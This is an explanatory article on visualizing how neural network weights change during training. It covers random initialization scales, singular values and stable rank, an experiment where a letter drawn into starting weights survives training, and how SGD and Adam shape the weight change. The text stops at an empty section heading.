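# Visualizing how neural network weights change in training, instead of the trained weights themselves

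## Weight matrices, random starting values and heatmaps

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from one set of weights and adjusts them slightly at each of many steps so that the network's outputs fit the training data better. The weights are arranged in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that are easy to draw as pictures. People usually draw the final weights, but they can instead subtract the starting weights and draw only the change that training made.

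### A layer as a matrix

Most networks are stacks of layers, and the core of a layer is one matrix multiplication. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) writes it as y = Wx + b, where x is a list of n input numbers, y is a list of d output numbers, W is a matrix with d rows and n columns, and b is a list of d offsets called biases. Each output belongs to one neuron. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to every output, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the neurons' activations, which the next layer takes as input.

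Suppose a layer has two inputs, two neurons and no biases, and its weight matrix has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 3). For the input (4, 1), the first neuron computes 1×4 − 2×1 = 2 and the second computes 0×4 + 3×1 = 3. Each row holds all the incoming weights of one neuron. Each column holds the weights that connect one input to every neuron in the layer, so raising the second input by 1 lowers the first neuron's output by 2 and raises the second's by 3.

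Software libraries differ in how they orient the weight matrix. The documentation for *Linear*, the basic layer in the popular deep learning library PyTorch, gives the shape as outputs by inputs, so each row holds one neuron's weights. Another Python library, scikit-learn, puts each neuron's weights in a column, so comparing pictures from the two requires swapping the rows and columns of one. The text below uses PyTorch's convention unless otherwise noted.

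A heatmap shows each entry of a matrix as a coloured cell. For weights, a sensible colour scale has a neutral colour at zero and contrasting colours for positive and negative values. Values beyond either limit of the scale get the colour at that end, so the same matrix can look quite different with different limits. An older alternative, the Hinton diagram, uses white squares for positive weights and black squares for negative ones, with larger squares for weights of larger magnitude. Matplotlib's *Hinton diagrams* gives code for drawing one.

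In a heatmap of a plain fully connected network's weights, the order of the hidden neurons has no meaning. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the picture but not the network's function, so neighbouring rows are no more likely to look alike than distant ones.

### Why training starts from random numbers

A network's weights need starting values before training, and giving them all the same value does not work. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains why. If all neurons in a layer start with identical weights, they compute the same output, receive the same gradient (the correction that training computes) and stay identical, so a layer of 256 neurons can compute no more than a single neuron could. In the chapter's test of a 16-neuron layer, the largest difference between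 two neurons' gradients was 0.00 with constant starting weights and between 0.09 and 0.21 with random ones, depending on the software.

The random starting weights must also be the right size. A neuron adds up n products of a weight and an input. If the weights are independent with mean zero and variance τ², and the inputs have a mean square of γ², then the output has variance n·τ²·γ². For the output to be about as large as the inputs, n·τ² must equal 1. The starting weights are therefore usually given a variance of about 1/n, which makes a typical weight about 1/√n. That is 0.036 with 784 inputs and 0.01 with 10,000.

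The rule has several versions. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, pointed out that the gradients flowing backwards also need a stable size, which calls for a variance of 1 over the number of *outputs*. They compromised on 2/(inputs + outputs). ReLU halves the mean square at each layer, so He and colleagues doubled the variance to 2/n. PyTorch still defaults to the heuristic that Glorot and Bengio criticized, which draws weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n and so gives a variance of only 1/(3n). For a roughly square layer, these versions differ only by a constant factor. All of them make starting weights smaller as layers get wider, which matters more here. For one well-known image network, He and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of 0.059 in the layers with 64 filters and 0.021 in those with 512.

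A network can fail to learn if its random starting weights are too small or too large. Dive into Deep Learning tests a network with ten hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. When the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by 0.0128, so almost nothing remains by the tenth layer. After ten passes through the data, the network's accuracy was still 10%, the same as guessing. With starting weights set by He and colleagues' rule, the same network reached between 85% and 87%. With a standard deviation of 1, the signal grows until the computation overflows.

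So the randomness in a weight picture is hard to avoid. Someone who wanted a cleaner picture could not just start a plain deep network from tiny weights, because it would not train. (Normalization layers, which rescale the activations at every step, and connections that skip over layers make networks more forgiving.)

### Starting weights, trained weights and the weight change

After T steps of training, every weight matrix satisfies

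W_T = W_0 + ΔW

where W_0 holds the starting weights, W_T the trained weights, and ΔW the weight change, which is W_T minus W_0, entry by entry. This is bookkeeping and assumes nothing about how training works. Take starting weights with rows (0.9, −1.1) and (−0.4, 0.7), and suppose that training adds 0.1 to every entry. The trained weights have rows (1.0, −1.0) and (−0.3, 0.8). The change is perfectly regular, and nobody could guess that from the trained weights alone.

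In training from scratch, W_0 contains random values drawn by one of the rules above. In fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network (the base model), W_0 is the base model's weight matrix, and the weight change is also called the fine-tuning difference. In this case, W_0 already has a lot of structure from the earlier training.

In a small enough network, we can watch W_0 turn into W_T directly. Fleuret's course handout *Looking at parameters* uses a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons that learns to tell points inside a disk from points outside it. Because there are only two inputs, each hidden neuron corresponds to a straight line in the plane, where its output before the ReLU is zero. The lines start out scattered at random, and training moves them into place around the disk. As the lines move, the hidden layer's activations change. When these changes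 are substantial, the process is called feature learning. A layer with thousands of inputs can't be drawn this way, so we need summaries of its weight matrix.

### Measuring a matrix

The simplest patterned matrix is an outer product. It comes from two lists of numbers, u and v, and its entry in row i and column j is u_i times v_j. For u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 4), the rows are (3, 4) and (6, 8). Every row is a multiple of v and every column is a multiple of u, so a heatmap of a large outer product has horizontal and vertical stripes, like plaid. As a layer, an outer product measures how much of v the input contains and outputs u scaled by that amount.

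Any matrix is a sum of such pieces. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as

W = σ_1·u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2·u_2v_2ᵀ + …

where each u_kv_kᵀ is the outer product of two lists of length 1, the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The strengths σ_k are the singular values, in decreasing order. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) as it is. Its singular values are 3 and 1. The decomposition is 3 times the matrix with ½ in every cell, plus 1 times the matrix with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½).

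Four numbers summarize a matrix's size and shape:

- The **spectral norm** is the largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input.
- The **Frobenius norm** is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The squared singular values have the same sum.
- The **stable rank** is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It is roughly the number of strong directions in the matrix.
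- The **entry size** is the root-mean-square of the entries, or the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries.

| Rows of the matrix | Singular values | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Stable rank | Entry size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | 3 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 | 1.58 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | √2 and √2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

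The second and third matrices have entries of the same size and differ by only one sign, but the second acts along only one direction, while the third acts along two. The gap between their spectral norms grows with matrix size. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of ones has a spectral norm of 1,000, while the same matrix with random signs has one of about 63. A heatmap's colours show the size of the entries, so they are a poor guide to how strongly a matrix acts on its inputs.

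These numbers are hard to interpret without a noise reference, which is the same measurement made on a random matrix of the same shape. For example, a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a stable rank of about 250, so a stable rank of 40 is low for a matrix of that size.

### Where raw weight pictures work

Pictures of trained weights have had one clear success, the first layer of networks that process images. Each weight there multiplies one pixel (or one colour channel of a pixel), so a neuron's row of weights can be rearranged into a small image. This image is informative because, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, a neuron responds most to an input that looks like its own weights. The images can be very clear in convolutional networks, where each neuron's small set of weights (a filter) slides across the whole input image. He et al. describe their first-layer filters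 as mostly detectors of edges and textures. Fleuret shows the first layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, where one filter responds to a round green spot on red and another to a diagonal red strip on blue.

Fully connected layers give messier pictures. The standard example is *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a page in scikit-learn's documentation. Its network has 784 inputs and 40 hidden neurons and is trained on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. After eight passes over 21,000 of the digits, it classifies 95.3% of the others correctly. The code draws the weights of 16 of the 40 neurons, each as a 28 × 28 grey image. All 16 images share one scale, which runs from half the smallest weight in the layer to half the largest. According to the page, the network may never have used weights that look unstructured, and very large weights may mean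 that the learning rate was too high or that there was too little regularization (a penalty on large weights). Longer training would make the images much smoother.

In an older release of the library, Laradji, Mueller and Qian's *_multilayer_perceptron.py* draws the starting weights uniformly at random from within √(6/(inputs + outputs)) of zero, which is between −0.085 and 0.085 for this network. The gradient for a weight is its input pixel times the neuron's error, averaged over a batch of images, plus a tiny term that shrinks the weight towards zero. The corner pixels of MNIST are blank in every image, so only the shrinking term affects their weights, and at the example's settings it removes well under 1% of a weight over the whole run. The corners of each "trained" image therefore show the random starting weights almost unchanged. Training can change the weights substantially only towards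 the middle, where the pen strokes fall. Each of the 16 images shows W_0 in some places and W_0 plus a change in others, on a single grey scale with no border marked between them.

Beyond the first layer, weights become hard to view even in a network with very clean filters. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) name three obstacles in *Visualizing Weights*. The first is missing context, because a column now stands for another hidden neuron instead of a pixel, and a large weight from that neuron explains little until someone works out what the neuron responds to. The second is that the interaction of interest may run through several matrices, so no single matrix contains it. The third is the number of weights. AlexNet's second layer has 192 filters with 64 channels each, or 12,288 pictures, and Fleuret finds it difficult to tell from them what the neurons do.

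One partial remedy, used by Voss and colleagues, is to compress the many input channels of a hidden convolutional layer into three and show those as red, green and blue. In these pictures, the weights of InceptionV1, another image classifier, have tidy spatial patterns, with horizontal bands near the end of the network. Voss and colleagues describe such a picture as a quick check that neurons are learning, and say it reveals little about what the weights do in the larger model. The method also depends on the layer having a spatial layout. An ordinary fully connected hidden layer has none, and a heatmap of its trained weights tends to look like static. Training may have hardly changed the layer, or it may have made an orderly change that the starting values hide. A visible pattern is ambiguous too, because in a fine-tuned model it may be left over from the base model. Interpreting a picture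 of weights therefore requires first working out which part of it came from training.

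## Why the starting values dominate a picture of trained weights

### A letter that survives training

Training can change weights so little that a pattern drawn into their starting values stays visible. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*. They used a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons each. They gave the 512 × 512 matrix between these layers ordinary random starting weights, then set every weight outside a bitmap of the letter "a" to zero. A heatmap of W_0 showed an "a" full of random values on a blank background. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the letter was still clearly visible, with no sign that it would fade.

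Jesus and colleagues trained the network on HASYv2, a collection of small black-and-white images of handwritten symbols, with 369 classes and about 150,000 training images. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, multiplies it by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. With batches of 128 images, 1,000 passes through the data come to about 1.2 million updates, which is a lot of training at a fairly high learning rate of 0.1. The network reached about the same loss (the error that training reduces) with or without the mark, whatever the mark's shape.

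The starting weights are zero in the blank background around the letter, so the trained weights there equal the weight change, ΔW. Inside the letter, the trained weights are W_0 + ΔW. The final heatmap shows both regions on the same colour scale, and the letter stays legible because most entries of ΔW are much smaller than the random starting values.

Jesus and colleagues also plotted the final value of each of this network's weights against its starting value. A weight that training doesn't change lies on the diagonal of such a plot. The final values were most concentrated on the diagonal, and their median was extremely close to it. But the spread around it was lopsided, because weights that started out large, whether positive or negative, tended to grow larger and keep their sign. ΔW is therefore not completely independent of the random starting values that hide it. Jesus and colleagues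 tentatively suggest that some weights happen to be slightly useful from the start, and that training keeps amplifying them.

Earlier histograms of final minus starting weights look similar. *Introspection* (Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) shows them for convolutional networks trained with SGD on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and for a fully connected network trained on MNIST with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each weight. In every case most weights hardly changed, while a very small subset changed massively, drifting steadily up or down during training. The average change over all weights can therefore hide a few that changed enough to stand out even in a raw heatmap.

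### When the mark disappears

Jesus and colleagues varied the width of both hidden layers from 10 to 1,000 neurons and measured the root-mean-square deviation, which is the entry size of ΔW over all the network's weights. On HASYv2, MNIST and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), wider networks needed a smaller deviation to reach a given loss. How visible the change is in a picture depends only on its size relative to the starting weights. Those shrink with width too, so the smaller deviation alone doesn't show that the change gets harder to see. Under the initialization rule they used, the starting weights between the two hidden layers have a standard deviation of 0.1 at 100 neurons and 0.03 at 1,000.

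Narrower networks could lose the letter. A HASYv2 network with 256 neurons per layer trained well for a while, then its loss shot up and the letter vanished. Networks diverged this way only below about 300 neurons, and they diverged later as the width approached that threshold. The threshold is specific to the architecture and the dataset, and the researchers found no such unstable networks on MNIST. The smallest networks did not diverge, but they drifted far from their starting weights and learned poorly. Above the threshold, a line through the peaks of the final values, plotted against the starting values, had a slope very close to 1 in every layer.

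From these results, Jesus and colleagues hypothesize that SGD can find good solutions *only* near the random starting weights. That is a large extrapolation from networks with two hidden layers and one simple training recipe. In the journal version, *Effect of Initial Configuration of Weights on Training and Function* (2021), they interpret the letter result more carefully, saying only that training leaves most weights close to their starting values.

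The training recipe does seem to matter. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studied residual networks, image classifiers with connections that skip over layers, and tested whether the final predictor on CIFAR-10 still depends on the *scale* of the random starting weights. The answer differed sharply between training regimes, and SGD with a low learning rate could fit the training data completely while the dependence remained. This test measures what the network computes. A heatmap of the weights could look the same whether or not the dependence remains, but the letter may not survive every recipe.

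### Why the change has small entries

So many updates leave so little visible trace mainly because random starting weights and weight changes distribute their strength differently. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) compares the two for a square hidden layer with n inputs and n neurons, assuming that the starting weights and an update both have a spectral norm of about 1.

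| n × n hidden layer | Stable rank | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Entry size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | n | 1 | √n | 1/√n |
| Update | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/n |

The cells show how each quantity scales with n, leaving out constant factors. A random matrix acts about equally strongly along many directions, so it needs larger entries to reach a given spectral norm. An update acts strongly along only a few directions, because it is an average of outer products, one for each training example in the batch. Its entries can therefore be √n times smaller for the same spectral norm.

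The comparison extends to any weight change. It follows from the definitions that a matrix's entry size is its spectral norm times the square root of its stable rank, divided by the square root of its number of entries. Since ΔW and W_0 have the same number of entries, that number cancels when we divide one entry size by the other:

entry size of ΔW / entry size of W_0 = (spectral norm of ΔW / spectral norm of W_0) × √(stable rank of ΔW / stable rank of W_0)

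This is exact for any two matrices of the same shape. The left side is what a heatmap makes visible.

The identity holds whether or not W_0 is random, so it also covers fine-tuning. Suppose the change from fine-tuning has a tenth of the base model's spectral norm and a hundredth of its stable rank. Its entries are then 1/10 × √(1/100) = 1/100 the size of the base model's, and a heatmap of the fine-tuned weights looks just like one of the base model.

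### A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons

Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix starts with independent random weights of variance 1/4,096. Their standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.0156. The matrix's spectral norm is close to that standard deviation times (√rows + √columns), which is (64 + 64)/64 = 2. Its Frobenius norm is about 4,096 × 1/64 = 64, so its stable rank is about 64²/2² = 1,024.

If training adds a single outer product with a spectral norm of 2, the change is as strong as the strongest direction in the starting weights. But its stable rank is 1, so its entries are only √(1/1,024) = 1/32 the size of the noise. The Frobenius norm of an outer product equals its spectral norm, so the entry size is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

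This change is almost invisible on a heatmap. A colour scale with 256 levels that covers three standard deviations of the starting values on either side of zero has steps of about 0.00037. The change shifts a typical cell by 1.3 steps, while the starting values have a standard deviation of 43 steps. The outer product would need a spectral norm of 64, which is 32 times that of the starting weights, for its entries to be as large as typical starting values.

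A single outer product is the extreme case, because training adds up many updates that point in different directions. If the change has a stable rank of 40 and the same spectral norm of 2, its entries are about a fifth the size of the noise, or 8 colour steps. This change is easier to detect by calculation, but the heatmap would still look mostly like noise.

Entries this small can still matter to the network because their contributions can add up while those of the starting weights mostly cancel. Suppose the outer product is 2uvᵀ, where every entry of u and v is either 1/64 or −1/64. Both lists then have length 1, and every entry of the change is 1/2,048 or −1/2,048. Suppose also that the layer's input entries are all 1 or −1, with the same signs as v. Each neuron adds up 4,096 products. The products from the starting weights have a typical size of 1/64 and random signs, so their sum has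 a magnitude of about √4,096 × 1/64 = 1. The products from the change are only 1/2,048 each, but within any one neuron they all have the same sign, so their sum has a magnitude of 4,096/2,048 = 2. The change therefore contributes about twice as much to the output as the starting weights do.

If the input's signs are instead unrelated to v, the products from the change also cancel, leaving only about √4,096/2,048 = 1/32. Whether a change with small entries matters therefore depends on the inputs the layer receives. These tend to line up with the change, since each update contains the inputs the layer received during training. Yang and colleagues checked this for single updates in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the alignment did not fall much even for large batches.

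### Which layers hide the most

For a random matrix with d rows and n columns, the stable rank is about dn/(√d + √n)². This is a quarter of the smaller dimension if the matrix is square, and approaches the smaller dimension if the other is much larger. The number of visible colour steps therefore depends mainly on the smaller dimension. The table is for an outer product with the same spectral norm as the starting weights, and uses the same colour scale as before.

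| Matrix (neurons × inputs) | Stable rank of W_0 | Entries of the change relative to the noise | Colour steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 4,096, a ten-class output layer | 9 | 1/3 | 14 |
| 40 × 784, as in scikit-learn's MNIST example | 27 | 1/5 | 8 |
| 512 × 512, as in the letter experiment without the letter | 128 | 1/11 | 4 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,024 | 1/32 | 1.3 |
| 16,384 × 16,384 | 4,096 | 1/64 | 0.7 |

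Small layers are a misleading guide to large ones. Someone who learns to read weight pictures on a network with 40 hidden neurons will see the effects of training despite the random starting values, and may expect the same of a layer with thousands of neurons.

In the output layer, though, the change may also be small relative to the starting weights in spectral norm. Yang and colleagues note that the standard rules for starting weights make the last layer of a wide network larger than their own rule does. For the 10 × 4,096 matrix, a variance of 1/4,096 gives a spectral norm of about 1.05, while their rule gives about 0.05, up to a constant factor. If training changes the layer by the amount their rule allows, the starting values can still hide the change.

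Measurements in image classifiers confirm that the relative change varies a lot between layers, but not in a simple way. For *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change* (2020), Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and AlexNet) for 150 passes on each of four datasets, with five random starts. After every pass, they summed the absolute changes in each layer's weights since the previous pass and divided by the sum of the layer's absolute weights.

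Later layers generally changed more than earlier ones. This was clearest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and was the hardest of the four tasks. In ResNet-18, the last of the four blocks of layers changed more than the others on CIFAR-100, about as much as the third on CIFAR-10, and less than the third on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. In VGG-19, the last layers changed less than any others on those two easier datasets. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the networks do not need the full capacity of their last layers for easy tasks.

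That is plausible, but their numbers don't directly measure how visible ΔW would be. They measure the change from one pass to the next, so a layer whose weights swing back and forth can score highly and still end up close to W_0. Also, the later layers of ResNet-18 are wider and start with smaller weights, so the same absolute change is a larger relative change there.

### Whether the weights move in wide networks

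People often say that the weights of very wide networks barely move during training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known measurement behind this. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers, at many widths n, on 128 MNIST digits for 131,072 steps of gradient descent. They then divided the Frobenius norm of the change in the weights by that of the starting weights, which gives the same ratio as comparing root-mean-square entry sizes. The ratio fell as 1/n in the layers between hidden layers and as 1/√n in the first and last layers. Making the network four times as wide therefore cuts the relative change to a quarter in the layers between hidden layers, but only to a half in the first and last.

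Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) took the small distance as a clue to why large networks do well on new data. In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, they found evidence that SGD implicitly limits the Euclidean distance between the starting and the trained weights, and argued that this restricts the network's effective capacity. They left open how and why SGD does this, and whether the limit is enough to explain the networks' performance on new data. The squared distance is the sum of the squared entries of the change, so it too is a measure of entries.

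Yang and colleagues tested whether the statement still holds for the spectral norm. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers, from 16 to 4,096 neurons wide, to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in 200 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network trained for 10,000 steps, using all 200 images at every step, and reached a training loss near zero. They trained every width under two recipes for scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width. The middle matrix starts from the same random distribution in both.

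In the neural tangent parametrization, which Lee and colleagues also used, the learning rate of the middle matrix shrinks as 1/n, where n is the width. The last layer starts out larger than in the maximal update parametrization, which makes the middle matrix's gradients √n times larger, but this only partly offsets the smaller learning rate. The relative change in spectral norm fell as 1/√n. In the maximal update parametrization, the learning rate of the middle matrix stays fixed, and the relative changes in spectral norm and in the hidden layer's values stayed roughly constant at all widths. The relative change in *Frobenius* norm still fell with width.

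The identity explains these results, as long as the stable rank of the change does not grow much with width. In the maximal update parametrization, the ratio of spectral norms is constant and the stable rank of W_0 grows as n, so the entries of the change should shrink as 1/√n relative to the noise, a factor of 16 between 16 and 4,096 neurons. In the neural tangent parametrization, the ratio of spectral norms also falls as 1/√n, which gives the 1/n that Lee and colleagues measured in the middle of their networks. In the first and last layers, the smaller dimension is the number of pixels or classes, which does not grow with the network, so only the factor from the spectral norms remains.

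Under either recipe, the individual entries of a wide hidden layer barely move relative to their starting size. The layer as a whole can still change substantially, because its relative change in spectral norm can stay the same at any width. A heatmap of the trained weights can't show whether the layer as a whole changed much.

How much the individual entries change depends on the optimizer. In *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) call the apparent lack of movement a numerical paradox. They expect optimizers that raise the stable rank of updates to produce substantial relative changes in Frobenius norm as well, unless the batches are too small.

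The same care applies to the hypothesis of Jesus and colleagues. They use root-mean-square deviation, so "near the starting weights" means near them entry by entry. A network's weights can stay that close while its hidden layers transform their inputs very differently than they did before training.

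## What the weight change is made of

Small changes to individual weights can still change a layer a lot if they are coordinated. This coordination comes from the gradient. For a single training example, a layer's gradient is an outer product, so under plain SGD the total weight change is a sum of outer products, one for each example at each step.

### One outer product per example

Suppose a layer computes y = Wh, where the input h is a list of pixels in the first layer and a list of activations in later ones. Let δ_i be the rate at which the loss rises as the layer's i-th output rises. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, calculates these rates from the last layer backwards, so the list δ is the layer's backward signal. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a tiny amount ε raises output i by ε·h_j and doesn't change the layer's other outputs, so the loss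 rises by δ_i·h_j·ε. The gradient for that weight is therefore δ_i·h_j, and the gradient for the whole matrix W is the outer product δhᵀ.

If SGD uses a learning rate of η and one example per step, the change after any number of steps is

ΔW = −Σ η δ hᵀ

where the sum runs over the steps. Both δ and h depend on the current weights, so the same image contributes a somewhat different outer product each time. Larger batches average the outer products of their examples. Momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps over into each new one, only gives the same outer products different weights.

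Suppose a layer with four inputs and three neurons receives h = (0, 1, 1, 0), the backward signal is δ = (0.5, −0.2, 0), and η = 0.1. The next step uses another training example, with h = (0, 0, 1, 1) and δ = (0, 0.3, −0.4).

| Neuron | First step adds | Second step adds | ΔW after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −0.05, −0.05, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −0.05, −0.05, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.02, 0.02, 0) | (0, 0, −0.03, −0.03) | (0, 0.02, −0.01, −0.03) |
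| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.04, 0.04) | (0, 0, 0.04, 0.04) |

In the first step, δ is positive for neuron 1, so its output was too high. The step lowers its weights from the two active inputs, which reduces its output on that example by 0.1. Neuron 3 has a backward signal of zero, so its weights don't change. After both steps, every row of ΔW is a mixture of the two input vectors, (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The first entry of both vectors is zero, so the first column of ΔW is still exactly zero.

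### What the first layer's change looks like

In the first layer, the inputs are the training images, so each neuron's row of ΔW is a weighted sum of those images, with some added and others subtracted. Only the coefficients in the sum differ between neurons. If two pixels have the same value in every image, their weights change by the same amount. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a row of ΔW tends to be much smoother than the random starting weights.

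A pixel that is zero in every training image puts a zero into every outer product, so its column of ΔW is exactly zero. The weights for MNIST's blank corners therefore keep their random starting values, and subtracting W_0 removes them. In *Over Parameterized Two-level Neural Networks Can Learn Near Optimal Feature Representations*, Fang, Dong and Zhang (2019) drew the weights of an MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons next to purely random weights. They noted that the corners of the trained images look random, much like the starting weights, while edges and task-specific patterns appear in the centre. They trained with Adam, which also leaves a weight unchanged if its gradient has always been zero. They used the pictures as evidence that networks learn their features instead of relying on random ones, but only the centre of each picture is relevant to that claim, because the corner weights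 never received a gradient.

Whole rows can stay unchanged too. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every training example, its backward signal is always zero, so its row of ΔW is zero. Its column in the next layer's ΔW is also zero, because that layer's input from the neuron is always zero. This row and column show up as blank lines in a heatmap of the change, but look like the surrounding noise in a heatmap of the trained weights.

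Preprocessing can affect how the weights for always-blank pixels change. Many recipes shift pixel values to a mean of zero, as *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) does for Fashion MNIST. If the recipe subtracts one average brightness from all pixels, an always-blank pixel becomes a constant negative number c instead of zero (about −0.42 with the usual constants for MNIST). Its column then changes by −ηc·Σδ, which is the same for every blank pixel. In an image of one neuron's weight change, the corners therefore have a uniform shade, which varies from neuron to neuron. If the recipe instead subtracts each pixel's own average, blank pixels stay at zero and their columns don't change.

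Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even weights that receive no gradient. *MLorc* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the update formula for AdamW, a popular version of Adam with weight decay. When the gradient is zero, the formula just multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay rate. After T such steps at a constant learning rate, the weight is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, that is 90% of the starting value after 10,000 steps and 37% after 100,000.

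The change therefore contains a negative copy of the starting noise, scaled to 10% in the first case and 63% in the second. This copy covers the entire matrix, not only the columns of blank pixels, so after long training with weight decay, a heatmap of ΔW can look like random noise again.

### Stripes in hidden layers

In a heatmap of a hidden layer's weight change, the outer products appear as stripes. Rows with a large backward signal and columns with a large input stand out, and the colours flip where the signal or the input changes sign.

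One set of stripes is hard to avoid if the inputs have a nonzero average, as ReLU activations do because they are never negative. Let h̄ be the average input. The sum then splits into two parts:

ΔW = −η(Σδ)h̄ᵀ − ηΣδ(h − h̄)ᵀ

The first part is a single outer product whose rows are each a multiple of the average input. Unless the backward signals cancel over training, it can be one of the strongest patterns in the heatmap. But it mostly raises or lowers each neuron's output by about the same amount on every example, and a change in the neuron's bias could have had nearly the same effect. Strong stripes in the heatmap may therefore have little to do with how inputs differ.

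### How many directions one update has

Gurung and Campbell (2026) derive in *Bi-Phase Training* that the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B, meaning at most B nonzero singular values, but far fewer of these may matter. Yang and colleagues computed single gradient updates for the middle 300 × 300 matrix of small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. The stable rank of these updates stayed below 10 even for large batches, although the maximum possible was 300. The result was similar at random initialization and after training.

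They describe this as surprising, but there are at least two plausible reasons for it. First, inputs share a common average, which favours the stripes described above. Second, every backward signal passes through the network's outputs. In a purely linear network with K outputs, each backward signal is a combination of the same K lists, so the gradient has a rank of at most K for any batch size. Nonlinear activations allow the rank to exceed K, though perhaps not by much.

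Transformers, the networks behind language models, may differ. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) finds that the inputs to the matrices inside transformer blocks have low stable rank, but the gradients typically have a large *nuclear rank*. The nuclear rank is the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by the sum of their squares, and it gives weak directions much more weight than the stable rank does. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.01 has a nuclear rank of 110 and a stable rank of 1.1. So the two findings are compatible, and a picture of a transformer's gradient could have one dominant set of stripes over many faint ones.

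### Adding up thousands of updates

The total weight change, ΔW, can have high rank even if every update has low rank. Ranks can add up, so T steps with batches of B examples can produce a change of rank up to T × B, or up to the maximum rank for a matrix of that size if that is smaller. Gurung and Campbell tracked the rank of ΔW in the second layer of a three-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10. With SGD and batches of 16, the rank was low after the first step but reached the maximum within a few steps. By the end of training, it was close to the maximum for every batch size.

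A weight change with full rank can still have more of a pattern than the starting weights, because rank counts a direction of negligible strength the same as a dominant one. Suppose each step adds to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix an outer product of strength 1 in a random direction and one of strength 0.01 in a fixed direction. After 10,000 steps, the fixed parts have added up to a strength of 100. The random parts have mostly cancelled. Their combined Frobenius norm is also about 100, but their spectral norm is less than 7. The sum has full rank but a stable rank of about 2.

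The example shows why a small consistent tendency can dominate the total weight change, although actual updates are neither random nor constant. Whether it does depends on how consistently the steps point in the same direction, which has to be measured.

### What Adam's rescaling does

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a variant, so their weight change is not a plain sum of outer products. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second (plus a tiny constant). The first training step therefore depends on little more than the sign of each gradient entry.

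Suppose both examples from the table arrive in a single batch. SGD's step is half the total in the last column and has rank 2. Adam's first step is the learning rate times the matrix with rows (0, −1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1, −1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which has rank 3. The entry that was −0.01 is now as large as the ones that were −0.05.

With Adam, a row of the first layer's ΔW is no longer a weighted sum of training images. A pixel near the edge that is lit in only a few images gets small gradients on average, but Adam divides by their typical size, so the pixel's weights can move about as far as those in the centre. Large changes at the edge of the picture therefore don't show that those pixels matter much for the task.

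Adam also raises the rank of the weight change. In Gurung and Campbell's network, it produced a high-rank change after one step, whatever the batch size. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) proves that AdamW's updates generically have full rank, and that this can happen even if every gradient is a multiple of the same outer product. In that case, the extra rank comes entirely from the tiny constant in AdamW's denominator, without which the update would be an outer product of signs. *Train High, Ship Low* also calls rank a coarse measure, since a full-rank matrix with one dominant singular value is still close to an outer product.

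The rescaling can also rotate the main directions. Shen and colleagues point out that it does not preserve the singular directions of the gradient. However, Yang and colleagues argue that in wide networks Adam's updates still line up with the layer's inputs much as SGD's do.

### The first large step

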